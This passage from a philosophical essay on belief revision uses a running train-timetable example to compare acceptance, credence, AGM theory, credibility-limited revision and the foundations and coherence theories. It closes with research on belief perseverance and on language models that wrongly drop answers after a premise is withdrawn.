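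Beliefs limit acceptance mainly by determining what it makes sense to plan on. Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with their beliefs. The man with the construction project budgets for the top of each range because he believes the costs could go that high, and he has no reason to budget for ten times as much. If Mara firmly believes no trains are running, she can suppose the 9:00 will run, but she cannot sensibly plan to catch it.

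A person can stop accepting something because of new evidence or because their purpose has changed. On Saturday Mara is going to the beach and will lose only an hour of sun if the train does not run, so she accepts N and sets off. On Monday she has the job interview, so she stops taking N for granted and reserves a taxi. Her credence in N is 0.9 on both days. The interview is not a rebutting defeater, because it gives her no reason to think that there is a disruption, or an undercutting one, because the station's records are as reliable as they were on Saturday. On Tuesday, with the interview over, she can accept N again without having learned anything about the trains.

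Stakes may affect what people know as well as what they accept. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Sarah, who has heard from a friend that the sandwich on the right side of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. She cannot tell them apart by looking. When a guest without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah can hand over the sandwich on the right. When the guest is her nephew, who could die from eating peanuts, she gives him tuna instead. Many people would say that Sarah knows which sandwich is which in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is the same.

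### Explaining the cases with credences and stakes

Mara's trip to the beach is weak evidence that acceptance is a separate attitude from belief. She ignores disruptions to keep her reasoning simple, and according to Paglieri, Bratman concedes that such cases do not settle the matter. The man's construction budget is better evidence, because he plans on something he thinks unlikely.

Paglieri argues that ordinary beliefs and goals can explain even this. The man believes that the costs could reach the top of the range and that this would ruin him, and he wants to avoid ruin. The accused man's friend believes the same things about the crime at dinner and on the jury, but he wants to be loyal at dinner and accurate on the jury. Gauderis (2014), in *On Theoretical and Practical Doxastic Attitudes*, separates a person's credence in a proposition from their policy on when to rely on it. For an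 ideally rational person, the credence and the expected consequences determine the policy. Mara's credence that the train will not run is 0.109, so a $20 taxi is worth reserving if missing the train would cost her more than $20 / 0.109, or about $183. She should therefore reserve one for the $1,000 interview but not for the beach.

But this calculation also takes things for granted, including that the taxi will come. Ross and Schroeder give the example of Renzo, who has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. The second train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. He has ignored the chance that the fares have changed or that someone will rob him on the way. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of decision theory, recognized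 that people have to treat some uncertain consequences as certain, or they would have far too many possibilities to consider. They can't always calculate beforehand which ones to ignore, because that calculation would also require ignoring some possibilities. Anyone who wants to explain everything by credences and stakes still has to explain how people choose what to leave out.

People can also make the same choice by different reasoning. In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) imagines two baseball fans who can each take one of two bets for free. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year, and the second pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins it again. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the second bet can't do worse and might do better. Mack is only fairly sure of the year, but he thinks the second bet is probably better. Both choose the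 second bet, but only Mack considers that he might have the year wrong.

Such differences can show up in behavior. Suppose missing the train would cost Mara $50. If she calculates, her expected loss is $5.45, so she will not pay $20 for a taxi. She will not pay it if she takes it for granted that the train will run, either. If the taxi costs $5, however, she will reserve one only if she calculates. A defender of credences can call taking the train for granted harmless rounding, since forgoing the $5 taxi costs her just 45 cents on average. That may justify the policy, but she is still using a premise, not a probability. Weisberg (2020), in *Belief In Psyontology*, concludes from a survey of cognitive psychology that people have both all-or-nothing and graded beliefs, and neither kind is more fundamental. This counts against reducing everything to credences, though it does not show that the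 all-or-nothing kind is voluntary.

Paglieri keeps a version of acceptance, defined as a disposition to believe or act on something under certain conditions. On this view, Mara is always disposed to ignore disruptions when little is at stake, and the interview only changes whether little is at stake. This makes her more consistent than she first appears. But Paglieri defines belief as readiness to act on a proposition whatever the circumstances, and few everyday beliefs would meet that standard. Mara would not bet her life on the timetable, so Paglieri would have to explain why she still counts as believing that it is current.

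### Belief as a starting point for reasoning

One could also define belief by its use in reasoning, without adding acceptance as a second attitude. Weatherson thinks that believing something is roughly being willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. On this view, what most people believe varies with what they are doing, much as drivers in Melbourne used a street directory in the car but would not have taken it hiking. Mara would believe N on Saturday, stop believing it on Monday and believe it again on Tuesday.

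Ross and Schroeder describe belief as more stable. They define it as a default disposition to treat something as true, which people can override when a mistake would have serious consequences. Mara can therefore believe N all along and set it aside for the interview. They prefer this to the view that belief is a credence above a threshold that rises with the stakes.

Whittle's *Belief, Information and Reasoning* (2012) gives a case that is hard to explain with a moving threshold. Rachel checks her bank balance and concludes that she cannot afford a safari and will be in the United States next summer. Later she considers buying a lottery ticket, since winning would pay for the safari. She can't use her earlier conclusion in deciding, because it implies that the ticket will lose. Yet when a friend phones that evening to ask whether she will be around next summer, she says yes without checking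 her balance again, so she must have kept the information even while she was unwilling to reason from it.

A defender of the moving threshold would say that it rose while Rachel was thinking about the lottery. But suppose she was also thinking of going with Miriam, and decided to buy the ticket partly because she believes Miriam is a safari guide. She could easily be less sure of Miriam's job than of losing the lottery. Any threshold low enough to let her rely on her belief about Miriam would then also let her rely on losing. Whittle concludes that there are two kinds of belief. One depends only on the information a person has stored, and the other also depends on which possibilities they are currently taking seriously. The interview gives Mara reason to take a disruption seriously without changing the information she has stored.

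These accounts explain Mara's behavior without Bratman's distinction, but they explain the construction budget less well. The man reasons from a figure of $60,000 although he thinks the bill will be lower. Willingness to use a premise in deliberation is therefore not enough for belief, and Weatherson's formal principle makes it only a necessary condition. A definition of belief based on this willingness needs a further condition to exclude the budget, such as that the person regards the premise as true.

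### Is ordinary belief weak?

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that believing something, in the everyday sense, only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Weatherson illustrates the argument with a television panelist who says, "I think Tranmere will win", about a soccer tournament with many teams. The remark seems sincere and appropriate even if the panelist gives Tranmere a fairly low probability and only considers it more likely to win than any other team. If thinking that something will happen counts as believing it, the panelist believes that Tranmere will win but would be foolish to plan on it.

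Part of the argument is about how English speakers use "believe" and "think". For example, "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't rain", which Hawthorne and colleagues treat as a sign that "think" is weak. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that several other everyday expressions for belief fail their tests for weakness, so people may have an ordinary concept of strong belief even if those two verbs are weak.

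If Hawthorne and colleagues are right, Mara can consistently believe that the train will run and still reserve a taxi. That would support separating belief from planning, but they would then need to say which attitude people plan with. Weatherson replies that he is interested in the state of mind involved in knowledge, whatever the English word "belief" means. He points out that philosophers of action usually hold that someone who intends an end, and believes a certain step is necessary for it, should intend the step. This principle fails for weak belief. If Mara intends to be at the coast by noon and merely thinks it likely that only the 9:00 will get her there, she can reasonably look for another way to go.

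## Is any belief immune to retraction?

Mara can retract anything she merely accepts whenever her purpose changes. It is harder to say whether she could have firm beliefs that no evidence should ever make her give up. The theories in the earlier sections give different answers, and a single mistake shows how they differ.

In default logic, Mara could not retract ¬R ("the 9:00 did not run") once she had recorded it as a fact while on the wrong platform. Suppose she makes the same mistake in every theory, recording ¬R as firmly as the theory allows. The stationmaster then proves to her that C ("the timetable is current") and N ("there was no disruption") are true, so by her conditional the train must have run.

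| Theory | What Mara can never retract | What happens when she learns C and N |
|---|---|---|
| Default logic | Every fact | If she adds C and N as facts, every sentence follows. |
| ASPIC+ | Axioms and whatever strictly follows from them | If she adds C and N as axioms, she accepts both R and ¬R, because no argument can attack either. |
| AGM with entrenchment | Logical truths | She gives up ¬R or her conditional, whichever is less entrenched. |
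| Ranking theory | Anything whose negation has infinite rank | "C and N" has infinite rank, so her new ranks are undefined. |
| Probability with conditionalization | Anything with a credence of 1 | "C and N" has a credence of 0, so she would have to divide by zero. |

A credence of 1 is permanent because if P(A) = 1, then P(A and E) = P(E) for every E, so P(A | E) = 1 whenever P(E) is above 0.

The mistake can do harm even without a contradiction. If the stationmaster tells Mara only that there was no disruption, and she cannot give up ¬R, she must conclude that her timetable is out of date, and she may throw away a good one. She can recover with an entrenchment ordering, as long as she trusts her conditional more than her eyes, or if her rank or credence for ¬R is below the maximum. On the foggy morning, when her credence in ¬R was 0.95, learning C and N would have raised her credence in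 R from 0.05 to 1.

### Why protect anything?

AGM's Success postulate is problematic because it requires a reasoner to accept all new information. Booth (2005), in *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*, gives the example of a six-year-old who comes home and says that he had lunch at school with King Gustav. A parent who obeyed Success would have to believe him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people have some beliefs, besides logical truths, that nothing can make them give up. Database designers similarly write constraints that no data entry can override, such as the rule that nobody has a negative age.

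Another argument for protecting some beliefs, a philosophical one, is that people can test a belief only by relying on other beliefs. To check her timetable, Mara has to trust the stationmaster and her own hearing, and if she doubted everything at once, she would have nothing to check it against. But this shows only that she must hold some beliefs fixed during each test, not that they must be the same ones every time. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who always need some planks to stand on but can eventually replace any of them.

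### Ways to refuse new information

In 1997 Makinson proposed *screened revision*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, it first decides whether to revise at all, then revises while protecting certain material. The reasoner has a set K of current beliefs and a set X of potential core beliefs, and its actual core is the overlap, X ∩ K. It accepts new information that is consistent with this core, giving up other beliefs where necessary, and ignores information that contradicts the core.

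If Mara's only core belief is her conditional, she accepts the stationmaster's news and gives up ¬R. If ¬R is in the core too, she refuses "C and N", though the stationmaster can still persuade her of C or N alone. If he tells her N and then C, she first decides that the timetable is out of date, and then that there was a disruption instead.

*Credibility-limited revision* is more general. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) starts with a set of credible sentences. If p is credible, the reasoner revises the belief set K by p in the usual way, so K ∘ p = K * p. If not, K stays the same, so K ∘ p = K.

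It is plausible that whatever a credible sentence implies is also credible, and that no contradiction is credible. A third condition, which also appears in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), is that "p or q" is credible only if at least one of p and q is credible by itself. Hansson and colleagues proved that a reasoner whose set of credible sentences meets these three conditions behaves exactly like one who has a set of core beliefs and rejects whatever contradicts it.

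The condition on "p or q" means that "credible" cannot simply mean "probable enough". Suppose Mara finds a report credible if its probability is at least 0.05. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, a report that any particular ticket won has a probability of only 0.01, so Mara finds none of these reports credible, even though one of them is certainly true. A person who refuses improbable reports may therefore only want better evidence, and is not necessarily protecting a core belief.

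A reasoner can lose a core belief even if she refuses all information that contradicts it. Suppose Mara's core belief is that the 9:00 leaves from platform 2 or platform 3, and she also believes it leaves from platform 2. She then learns that it does not leave from platform 2. She accepts this because it is consistent with her core belief, but the AGM postulates would allow her to discard all her old beliefs in response, including the core one. Makinson's second step prevents this. Hansson and colleagues prevent it by adding a postulate, *strong regularity*, which requires a reasoner to believe, after any revision, every sentence whose negation is not credible.

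An entrenchment ordering can also protect beliefs from retraction. If we drop the Maximality postulate, beliefs other than logical truths can be at the top of the ordering, and the reasoner refuses any news that contradicts one of them.

*Shielded contraction* protects beliefs from removal in the same way. The reasoner has a set of retractable sentences, and if someone asks it to give up a belief outside that set, it changes nothing. This matters when nobody has made a contrary claim, such as when a friend asks Mara to suspend judgment about her conditional for the sake of argument.

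With all these methods, the reasoner accepts new information whole or not at all, which can waste good information. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, imagines a parent whose son says that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase in the living room. The parent should probably believe that the vase is broken, but not that a dinosaur broke it. In *selective revision*, which Fermé developed with Hansson, the reasoner replaces the new information p with a statement f(p), normally one that p implies, and revises by that instead, so K ∘ p = K * f(p). Someone still has to choose f, which determines which parts of p the reasoner accepts.

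*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends this method to news that the world has changed. The part of the news that the reasoner can accept may then differ between the possibilities they are considering. Suppose Mara hears that someone has just locked the front and back doors of the station café, but is not sure it has a back door. She can accept the whole report for the case where there is a back door, and only the part about the front door for the case where there is not.

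News can also count against a belief without being credible enough to accept. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) adds a grade of *allowable* information between credible and rejected. If allowable information contradicts a belief, the reasoner drops the belief without adding a new one. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) has a similar middle level. Mara could sensibly treat her neighbor's remark, "your timetable is out of date," as allowable. She would then stop believing C without coming to believe that it is false.

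A reasoner can refuse news without protecting any belief permanently. In *semi-revision*, it adds the news to its belief base, even if this creates a contradiction, and then restores consistency by removing whatever it values least, which may be the news itself. Krister Segerberg's *irrevocable revision* instead gives everything the reasoner learns the permanent status of a logical truth. If later news contradicts something it has learned, the reasoner ends up believing everything. Mara's mistake would be as disastrous under irrevocable revision as in default logic.

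### Correcting a mistake in the core

Once ¬R is one of Mara's core beliefs, no amount of ordinary evidence can remove it. Booth points out that a reasoner with an unchanging core would reject a claim that contradicts it whether it heard the claim once or a billion times. He finds this reasonable if a single source keeps repeating itself, but he accepts that one might expect repeated reports to weaken a core belief gradually. If twenty passengers independently told Mara they saw the train leave, she should begin to doubt ¬R.

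Booth's solution is a second kind of revision, which uses information from highly trusted sources to change the core. Suppose the parent who dismissed the story about King Gustav turns on the television news and hears that the king made a surprise visit to a local school that day. The parent treats this as core information and gives up the firm belief that the king would not be at a school. The son's story no longer contradicts the core, so the parent can believe it. For this to work, the parent has to remember the rejected story. In Booth's construction, the reasoner stores ordinary and core information in separate lists and works out its beliefs from both.

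Mara could correct her mistake in the same way if she counted the stationmaster's proof as core information. But then ¬R was protected only against evidence from less trusted sources, so it was never immune to retraction. She also still has to decide which sources to trust enough to count their evidence as core.

### Quine and Cromwell's rule

W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) gives the classic argument against immunity. Quine held that we test beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, a person has to change something in the group, but can keep any particular statement by changing enough of the others. Mara could keep ¬R by deciding that the stationmaster forged the records. Quine concluded for the same reason that "no statement is immune to revision". He included the laws of logic, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the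 law of excluded middle, which is that every statement of the form "p or not p" is true.

If Quine is right that people can keep any belief by changing enough others, the fact that someone has never given up a belief is no evidence that it is true. His claim that even the laws of logic can be revised is harder to defend. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people may stop accepting a sentence because its words have changed meaning, which is different from discovering that they were wrong. If someone insists that a three-year-old is an adult, we suspect that they mean something unusual by "adult". Quine himself later wrote that people who deny a law of logic are only changing the subject.

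In 1978 Hilary Putnam argued that at least one principle is immune to retraction: that not every statement is both true and false. This seems right, because a reasoner who gave it up could no longer treat a failed prediction as a reason to change anything. The AGM theory doesn't help us decide how much more of logic is immune. Logical truths are at the top of its entrenchment ordering because its founders fixed the rules of logic in advance, not because they compared the evidence for logic with the evidence for other beliefs.

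Probabilists have a rule similar to Quine's claim. It reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it *Cromwell's rule* after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Suppose Mara's credence that the 9:00 ran is 0.001, and independent witnesses tell her that it did. If each is 20 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, two witnesses raise her credence to about 0.29 and three raise it to about 0.89. If she starts at 0, her credence stays at 0 however many witnesses she hears.

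Conditionalization breaks Cromwell's rule because it treats evidence as certain. Someone who wants to follow Cromwell's rule strictly has to use Jeffrey's rule instead.

No one can follow Cromwell's rule for every possibility, either. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line. At most ten points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. A line has too many points for these groups to cover them all, so nearly every point has a probability of 0, yet the dart lands on one of them. A credence of 0 therefore doesn't always mean that something is impossible. Some probabilists take conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division, so that P(A | E) can have a value even when P(E) is 0. On that approach, Mara could have a credence of 1 in ¬R and still give it up after learning C and N.

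### Certain, but open to correction

Isaac Levi defended a similar combination. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he distinguished being certain of something from being committed never to change one's mind about it. As long as Mara believes ¬R, she does not consider it a serious possibility that the train ran, and she reasons from ¬R without hedging. But she could later have a good reason to give up ¬R. A source she had already resolved to trust, such as the stationmaster, may contradict her. Or someone may propose a rival theory that would explain a great deal, which she cannot evaluate fairly while assuming that it is false.

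The second reason is puzzling, because Mara is certain that the rival theory is false and so seems to have no reason to consider it. Levi answers that she cannot acquire a false belief just by giving up a belief. She loses only information, and the prospect of a better explanation may justify that loss. However, she might later accept the rival theory, which would be a mistake according to her current beliefs. Levi thought that inquirers should try to avoid error in their next change of belief and not worry about later changes. This is a strange restriction for anyone who cares about the truth, so his first reason is more convincing.

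Levi's view explains how Mara can be equally certain of two beliefs and still find one more entrenched. On his account, entrenchment depends on how much valuable information she would lose by giving up a belief, not on how likely she thinks it is to be false.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. The probability of a hypothesis H is P(H | E), where E is everything the person now knows and P is a fixed starting distribution independent of E. Anything a person knows therefore has a probability of 1. But people can lose knowledge. In one of Williamson's examples, someone sees a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag, and so knows that the bag contains a black ball. The person then draws a ball and puts it back, thousands of times, and it is red every time. At some point the person no longer knows this. Repeated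 conditionalization would keep the probability that the bag contains a black ball at 1. Williamson instead returns to P and conditionalizes on what the person still knows, so the probability can fall.

Only truths can be known, so on this view ¬R was never part of Mara's evidence. At most she knew that no train came to the platform where she was standing, which is consistent with everything the stationmaster told her. This describes her mistake well, but it would not have helped her avoid it, because it seemed to her that she knew ¬R. Williamson accepts that people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is.

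*A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008), by the logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, applies the distinction to information. *Hard information* comes from a source that cannot be wrong, and a reasoner who receives it deletes every possible world it rules out. *Soft information* comes from a trusted source that could be wrong, so the reasoner only reorders the worlds, for example by Nayak's lexicographic revision.

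If Mara treats what she saw as hard information, she deletes CN, the only world in which the train ran. The stationmaster's proof then rules out the other three, leaving her with no worlds. If she treats what she saw as soft information, she makes CN the least plausible world but keeps it. The stationmaster's proof then leaves CN as the only possibility, and she concludes that the train ran.

Baltag and Smets also define a *safe belief* as one that no true information would overturn, although false information might. Mara's belief in ¬R was not safe, because learning which platform she was on could have overturned it. But she could not have known it was unsafe without knowing about the platform.

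### What would settle the dispute?

Psychologists could investigate whether people have beliefs that no evidence would change. Finding such beliefs would not settle whether people should have them.

We can compare protecting a belief about the world with holding it very firmly. If Mara hears from only two of the witnesses, she should still think that the train probably did not run, so protecting ¬R saves her the calculation and does no harm. If she hears from a third, protecting ¬R makes her miss the truth. Whether protection is worthwhile therefore depends on how often firm beliefs turn out to be wrong and how much contrary evidence is likely to arrive. No such comparison can settle the question about logic, because making it requires logic. For logic, the issue is whether it makes sense to give up a principle such as Putnam's and go on reasoning.

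Whether a belief in a program is immune to retraction depends partly on the designer, who decides which entries the program's own reasoning can change and can let a human supervisor correct the rest. In a railway's database, for example, ¬R could be a fact that the stationmaster can delete but the program's reasoning cannot change. Before the stationmaster deletes it, the program may already have inferred from ¬R that the timetable is out of date. That conclusion will remain unless the program can also find the conclusions that depended on ¬R.

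## Must a reasoner remember its reasons?

A truth maintenance system records a reason for each belief, so it can find every conclusion that rested on a deleted fact. People forget most of their reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether people should try harder to remember them. According to the *foundations theory*, a person should hold a belief only while they have an adequate reason for it, and the chain of reasons must end, without going in a circle, in beliefs that need no further support. According to the *coherence theory*, it does not matter where a belief came from, as long as it fits with the person's other beliefs.

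### Harman's two principles

Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986) by contrasting two principles. Under *negative undermining*, a person should stop believing something once they no longer associate the belief with an adequate justification. Under *positive undermining*, which Harman accepted, they should stop only if they come to believe that their reasons for it are no good.

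Suppose Mara read in her timetable last spring that a train leaves at 9:00 on weekdays. By autumn she remembers the train but not where she read about it. Under negative undermining, she has to give up the belief as soon as she forgets its source, although nothing has cast doubt on it. Under positive undermining, she may keep the belief. But if her neighbor then says that the timetable contained misprints, she will still keep it, because she no longer knows that it came from the timetable.

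In a review of the book, Feldman (1989) reports two arguments for Harman's choice. The first is that people generally cannot remember their justifications, so the foundations theory implies that they should abandon most of what they believe. The second is that they should not try to remember them, because this would fill their minds with information they do not need. Harman's general rule is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) explains that he also used this rule to argue that people need not believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. The rule works better for logical consequences than for justifications, because "The 9:00 runs or the moon is made of cheese" is of no use to Mara, while "I got this from the timetable" could one day help her correct a dozen mistakes.

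Feldman objects that Harman overlooked a third possibility, that people often acquire a new justification after losing the original one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. Suppose instead that he believed it would be sunny for next Sunday's family picnic, with neither a forecast nor any such general grounds for trusting the belief. Harman's principle would let him keep that belief, but Feldman thinks it would be unjustified.

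Feldman's proposal answers the charge that anyone who requires justification must give up most of their beliefs. Mara can keep believing in the 9:00 train because she is usually right about trains. But this new justification supports all her beliefs about trains equally, so it does not help her find the ones that came from a faulty timetable.

### Can an ordering replace the records?

Gärdenfors also defended the coherence theory. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) quotes him as saying that the benefits of tracking the sources of beliefs "are, by far, outweighed by the costs". Gärdenfors argued that people seldom learn that a justification has failed, so most of their beliefs would remain justified even if they never checked.

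He also thought that an entrenchment ordering already contains much of the information in a record of reasons. In his example, a person believes that it is raining (r) and that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and so believes that Oscar is wearing his hat (h). If the person then gives up r, in AGM they keep h exactly when r < r ∨ h. Since r is equivalent to (r ∨ h) ∧ (r ∨ ¬h), and a conjunction is only as entrenched as its less entrenched part, this holds exactly when r ∨ ¬h < r ∨ h.

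In ordinary language, r ∨ ¬h means "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining", and r ∨ h means "if it is not raining, Oscar is wearing his hat". Someone who thinks Oscar wears his hat only in the rain holds r ∨ ¬h more firmly than r ∨ h, and gives up h when they give up r. Someone who thinks he wears it in all weathers holds r ∨ h more firmly, and keeps h. Neither needs to record separately why they believe Oscar is wearing his hat.

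Gärdenfors considered generalizing this into Spohn's definition, by which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first also means giving up the second. Doyle replies that the definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Before she leaves for the station, Mara believes R ("the 9:00 runs") because of her timetable and what a clerk told her. She would keep R if she gave up only one of these sources, so by the definition neither is a reason for R. The definition also allows circular reasons, as Gärdenfors acknowledged.

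Doyle also disputes Gärdenfors's claim that an ordering takes less work to maintain than reasons do. If an ordering contains all the information in the reasons, a reasoner has to update it whenever it finds a new reason. Ignoring the work of translating between the two, this should take at least as much effort as updating the reasons directly. Doyle had no precise figure for the work of updating an ordering, so his argument shows mainly that Gärdenfors had not established that it takes less. The argument also concerns computers, whereas a person may easily sense that one belief is firmer than another but struggle to recall a reason.

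Harman complains that the foundations theory makes people give up beliefs too readily. Doyle answers that a program can treat the absence of a challenge as a reason. For each belief, the programmer adds a justification with nothing on its in-list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on its out-list. The program then keeps a belief after losing the original reason for it, as Harman recommends. The same machinery can therefore carry out either policy, but this does not show which policy is better. Doyle adds that a program can record reasons without consulting them at every step, and that he and Michael Wellman had designed one that used them only when this seemed convenient.

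Doyle left open how the two theories are related mathematically. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that they are equivalent. This result makes it harder to claim that only one of them can describe sensible revision, but it does not settle whether a person or a program with limited memory should store reasons or an ordering.

### The same beliefs on different bases

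Two people can hold the same beliefs and still respond differently to the same news. In Sven Ove Hansson's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's basic beliefs are p and q. Bob's are p and p ↔ q (Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it). The same conclusions follow from each pair, so the two men have the same belief set but different belief bases.

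Both now learn that the party will not support the subsidy, and both replace p with ¬p. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob keeps p ↔ q and concludes that she will not. A theorist who works with belief sets can explain the difference by ranking q above p ↔ q for Abe and below it for Bob. In both explanations, a list of everything the two men believe is not enough to predict how each will revise his beliefs.

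The choice between belief sets and belief bases also matters when someone gives up a belief and later regains it. AGM's *Recovery* postulate for contraction is

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The recovery postulate requires that a reasoner who gives up a belief p and then adds it back regains every belief they started with. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds that there is one.

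In Hansson's counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had at least one child, but Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

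This happens because the reader's original belief set contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having a son. Recovery requires the reader to keep this conditional after giving up the belief in any children, even though its only support came from the novel. When the reader learns that there was a child, the conditional implies that there was a son. A belief base avoids the problem. If the base contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the reader removes both and loses the conditional too, because it was never in the base.

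Recovery makes no difference when a reasoner replaces an old belief with its opposite. If the reader had learned that Cleopatra had no children, "if she had a child, she had a son" would follow from that news anyway. Pollock and Gillies note in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that AGM's founders could derive their basic postulates for revision without using Recovery. Recovery causes trouble only when someone loses a reason for a belief without gaining a reason to deny it, which is the situation Harman's principles are about.

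Theorists have tried to drop Recovery while keeping belief sets. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied *severe withdrawal*, in which a reasoner who gives up p keeps only the beliefs more entrenched than p. But this removes too many beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal rules out at least one of these changes. Hansson considers it an open problem to find a plausible method that works on belief sets without satisfying Recovery.

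Hansson warns against equating belief bases with the foundations theory and belief sets with the coherence theory. Doyle (1990) comes close to doing so in *Rational Belief Revision*, where he describes foundational theories as allowing direct changes only to the statements in a finite list. Coherence theorists think that beliefs support one another, but they hardly mean to include beliefs such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which a person holds only because they believe it is Paris. A belief set contains endless consequences of this kind, which add nothing to its coherence.

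The identification fails for belief bases too. Once Mara has forgotten where she learned about the 9:00, she can list "a train leaves at 9:00" in her base as a belief held in its own right. The base then contains no reason for it, and she is following Harman. A base containing the beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter need not mention the book, so it would not explain why a remark about historical novels should make the reader give up those beliefs.

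Pollock and Gillies therefore argue that a theory of revision has to include the arguments behind a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. A defender of AGM could answer that the entrenchment ordering reflects those arguments, as it did for Abe and Bob. But someone has to know the arguments to get the ordering right, so Pollock and Gillies think it better to start from them.

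### What people keep after losing their reasons

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested what happens when people learn that the evidence for a belief was worthless. In two experiments, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that was new to them. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, and later explained that they had chosen this result at random before she began.

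The participants' impressions of their own ability largely outlasted this explanation, and so did observers' impressions in the second experiment. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. When Ross and colleagues also described perseverance and how it works, the participants generally lost their false impressions of themselves.

According to Doyle, Harman took experiments like these to show that people do not keep track of how their beliefs depend on one another. But the experiments do not show that people reason well without keeping track. A participant who accepts the explanation believes that the feedback was no good. If the feedback was her only reason for thinking she was perceptive, even positive undermining requires her to stop thinking so.

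She may have had other reasons for the belief by then. After hearing that she had done well, she might have remembered times when she correctly guessed how a friend was feeling. Those memories could be accurate, and the experimenters have said nothing to discredit them. A program that recorded them as a second justification would also keep the belief. But she would have remembered different occasions if the experimenters had said she did badly. To correct the mistake, she would also need to remember why she had looked for those memories.

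Psychologists have found a similar pattern with news reports, called the *continued influence effect*. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained features of the fire. They did so less often if the messages gave another cause, such as arson.

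A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, covering 32 studies and 6,527 participants, found that misinformation still had a small effect on average after a correction, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05. People therefore do respond to corrections. The warehouse experiments suggest that they give up an explanation more easily when they have a replacement, though neither of Harman's principles requires one.

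### What language models drop too soon

A reasoner can also make the opposite mistake and give up a conclusion that still has support. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten language models for both mistakes in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model must choose whichever candidate has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because it has the highest score. In other versions, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

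All ten models were right every time before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right on average in 93.1 percent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of cases where it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also used three existing sets of problems. bAbI requires a model to keep track of changing facts, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in percent, both when the models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason:

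| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

When the answer should stay the same, writing a reason reduced errors in every task, but many remained. The direction of the errors varied by task, and on bAbI the models' direct answers were worse when the answer should change. Results also differed greatly between models. On the candidate task, Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent for Qwen3-14B and 29.2 percent for a smaller Qwen model.

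The scores and the rule were still in the conversation, so these models had not lost their evidence, as a person who forgets a source has. In some of the written reasons, the model seems to have taken the withdrawal of a candidate's priority to mean that the candidate was no longer eligible, and compared only the other two. This misreading is understandable, because people who withdraw a reason and repeat the question often mean that the first answer was wrong.

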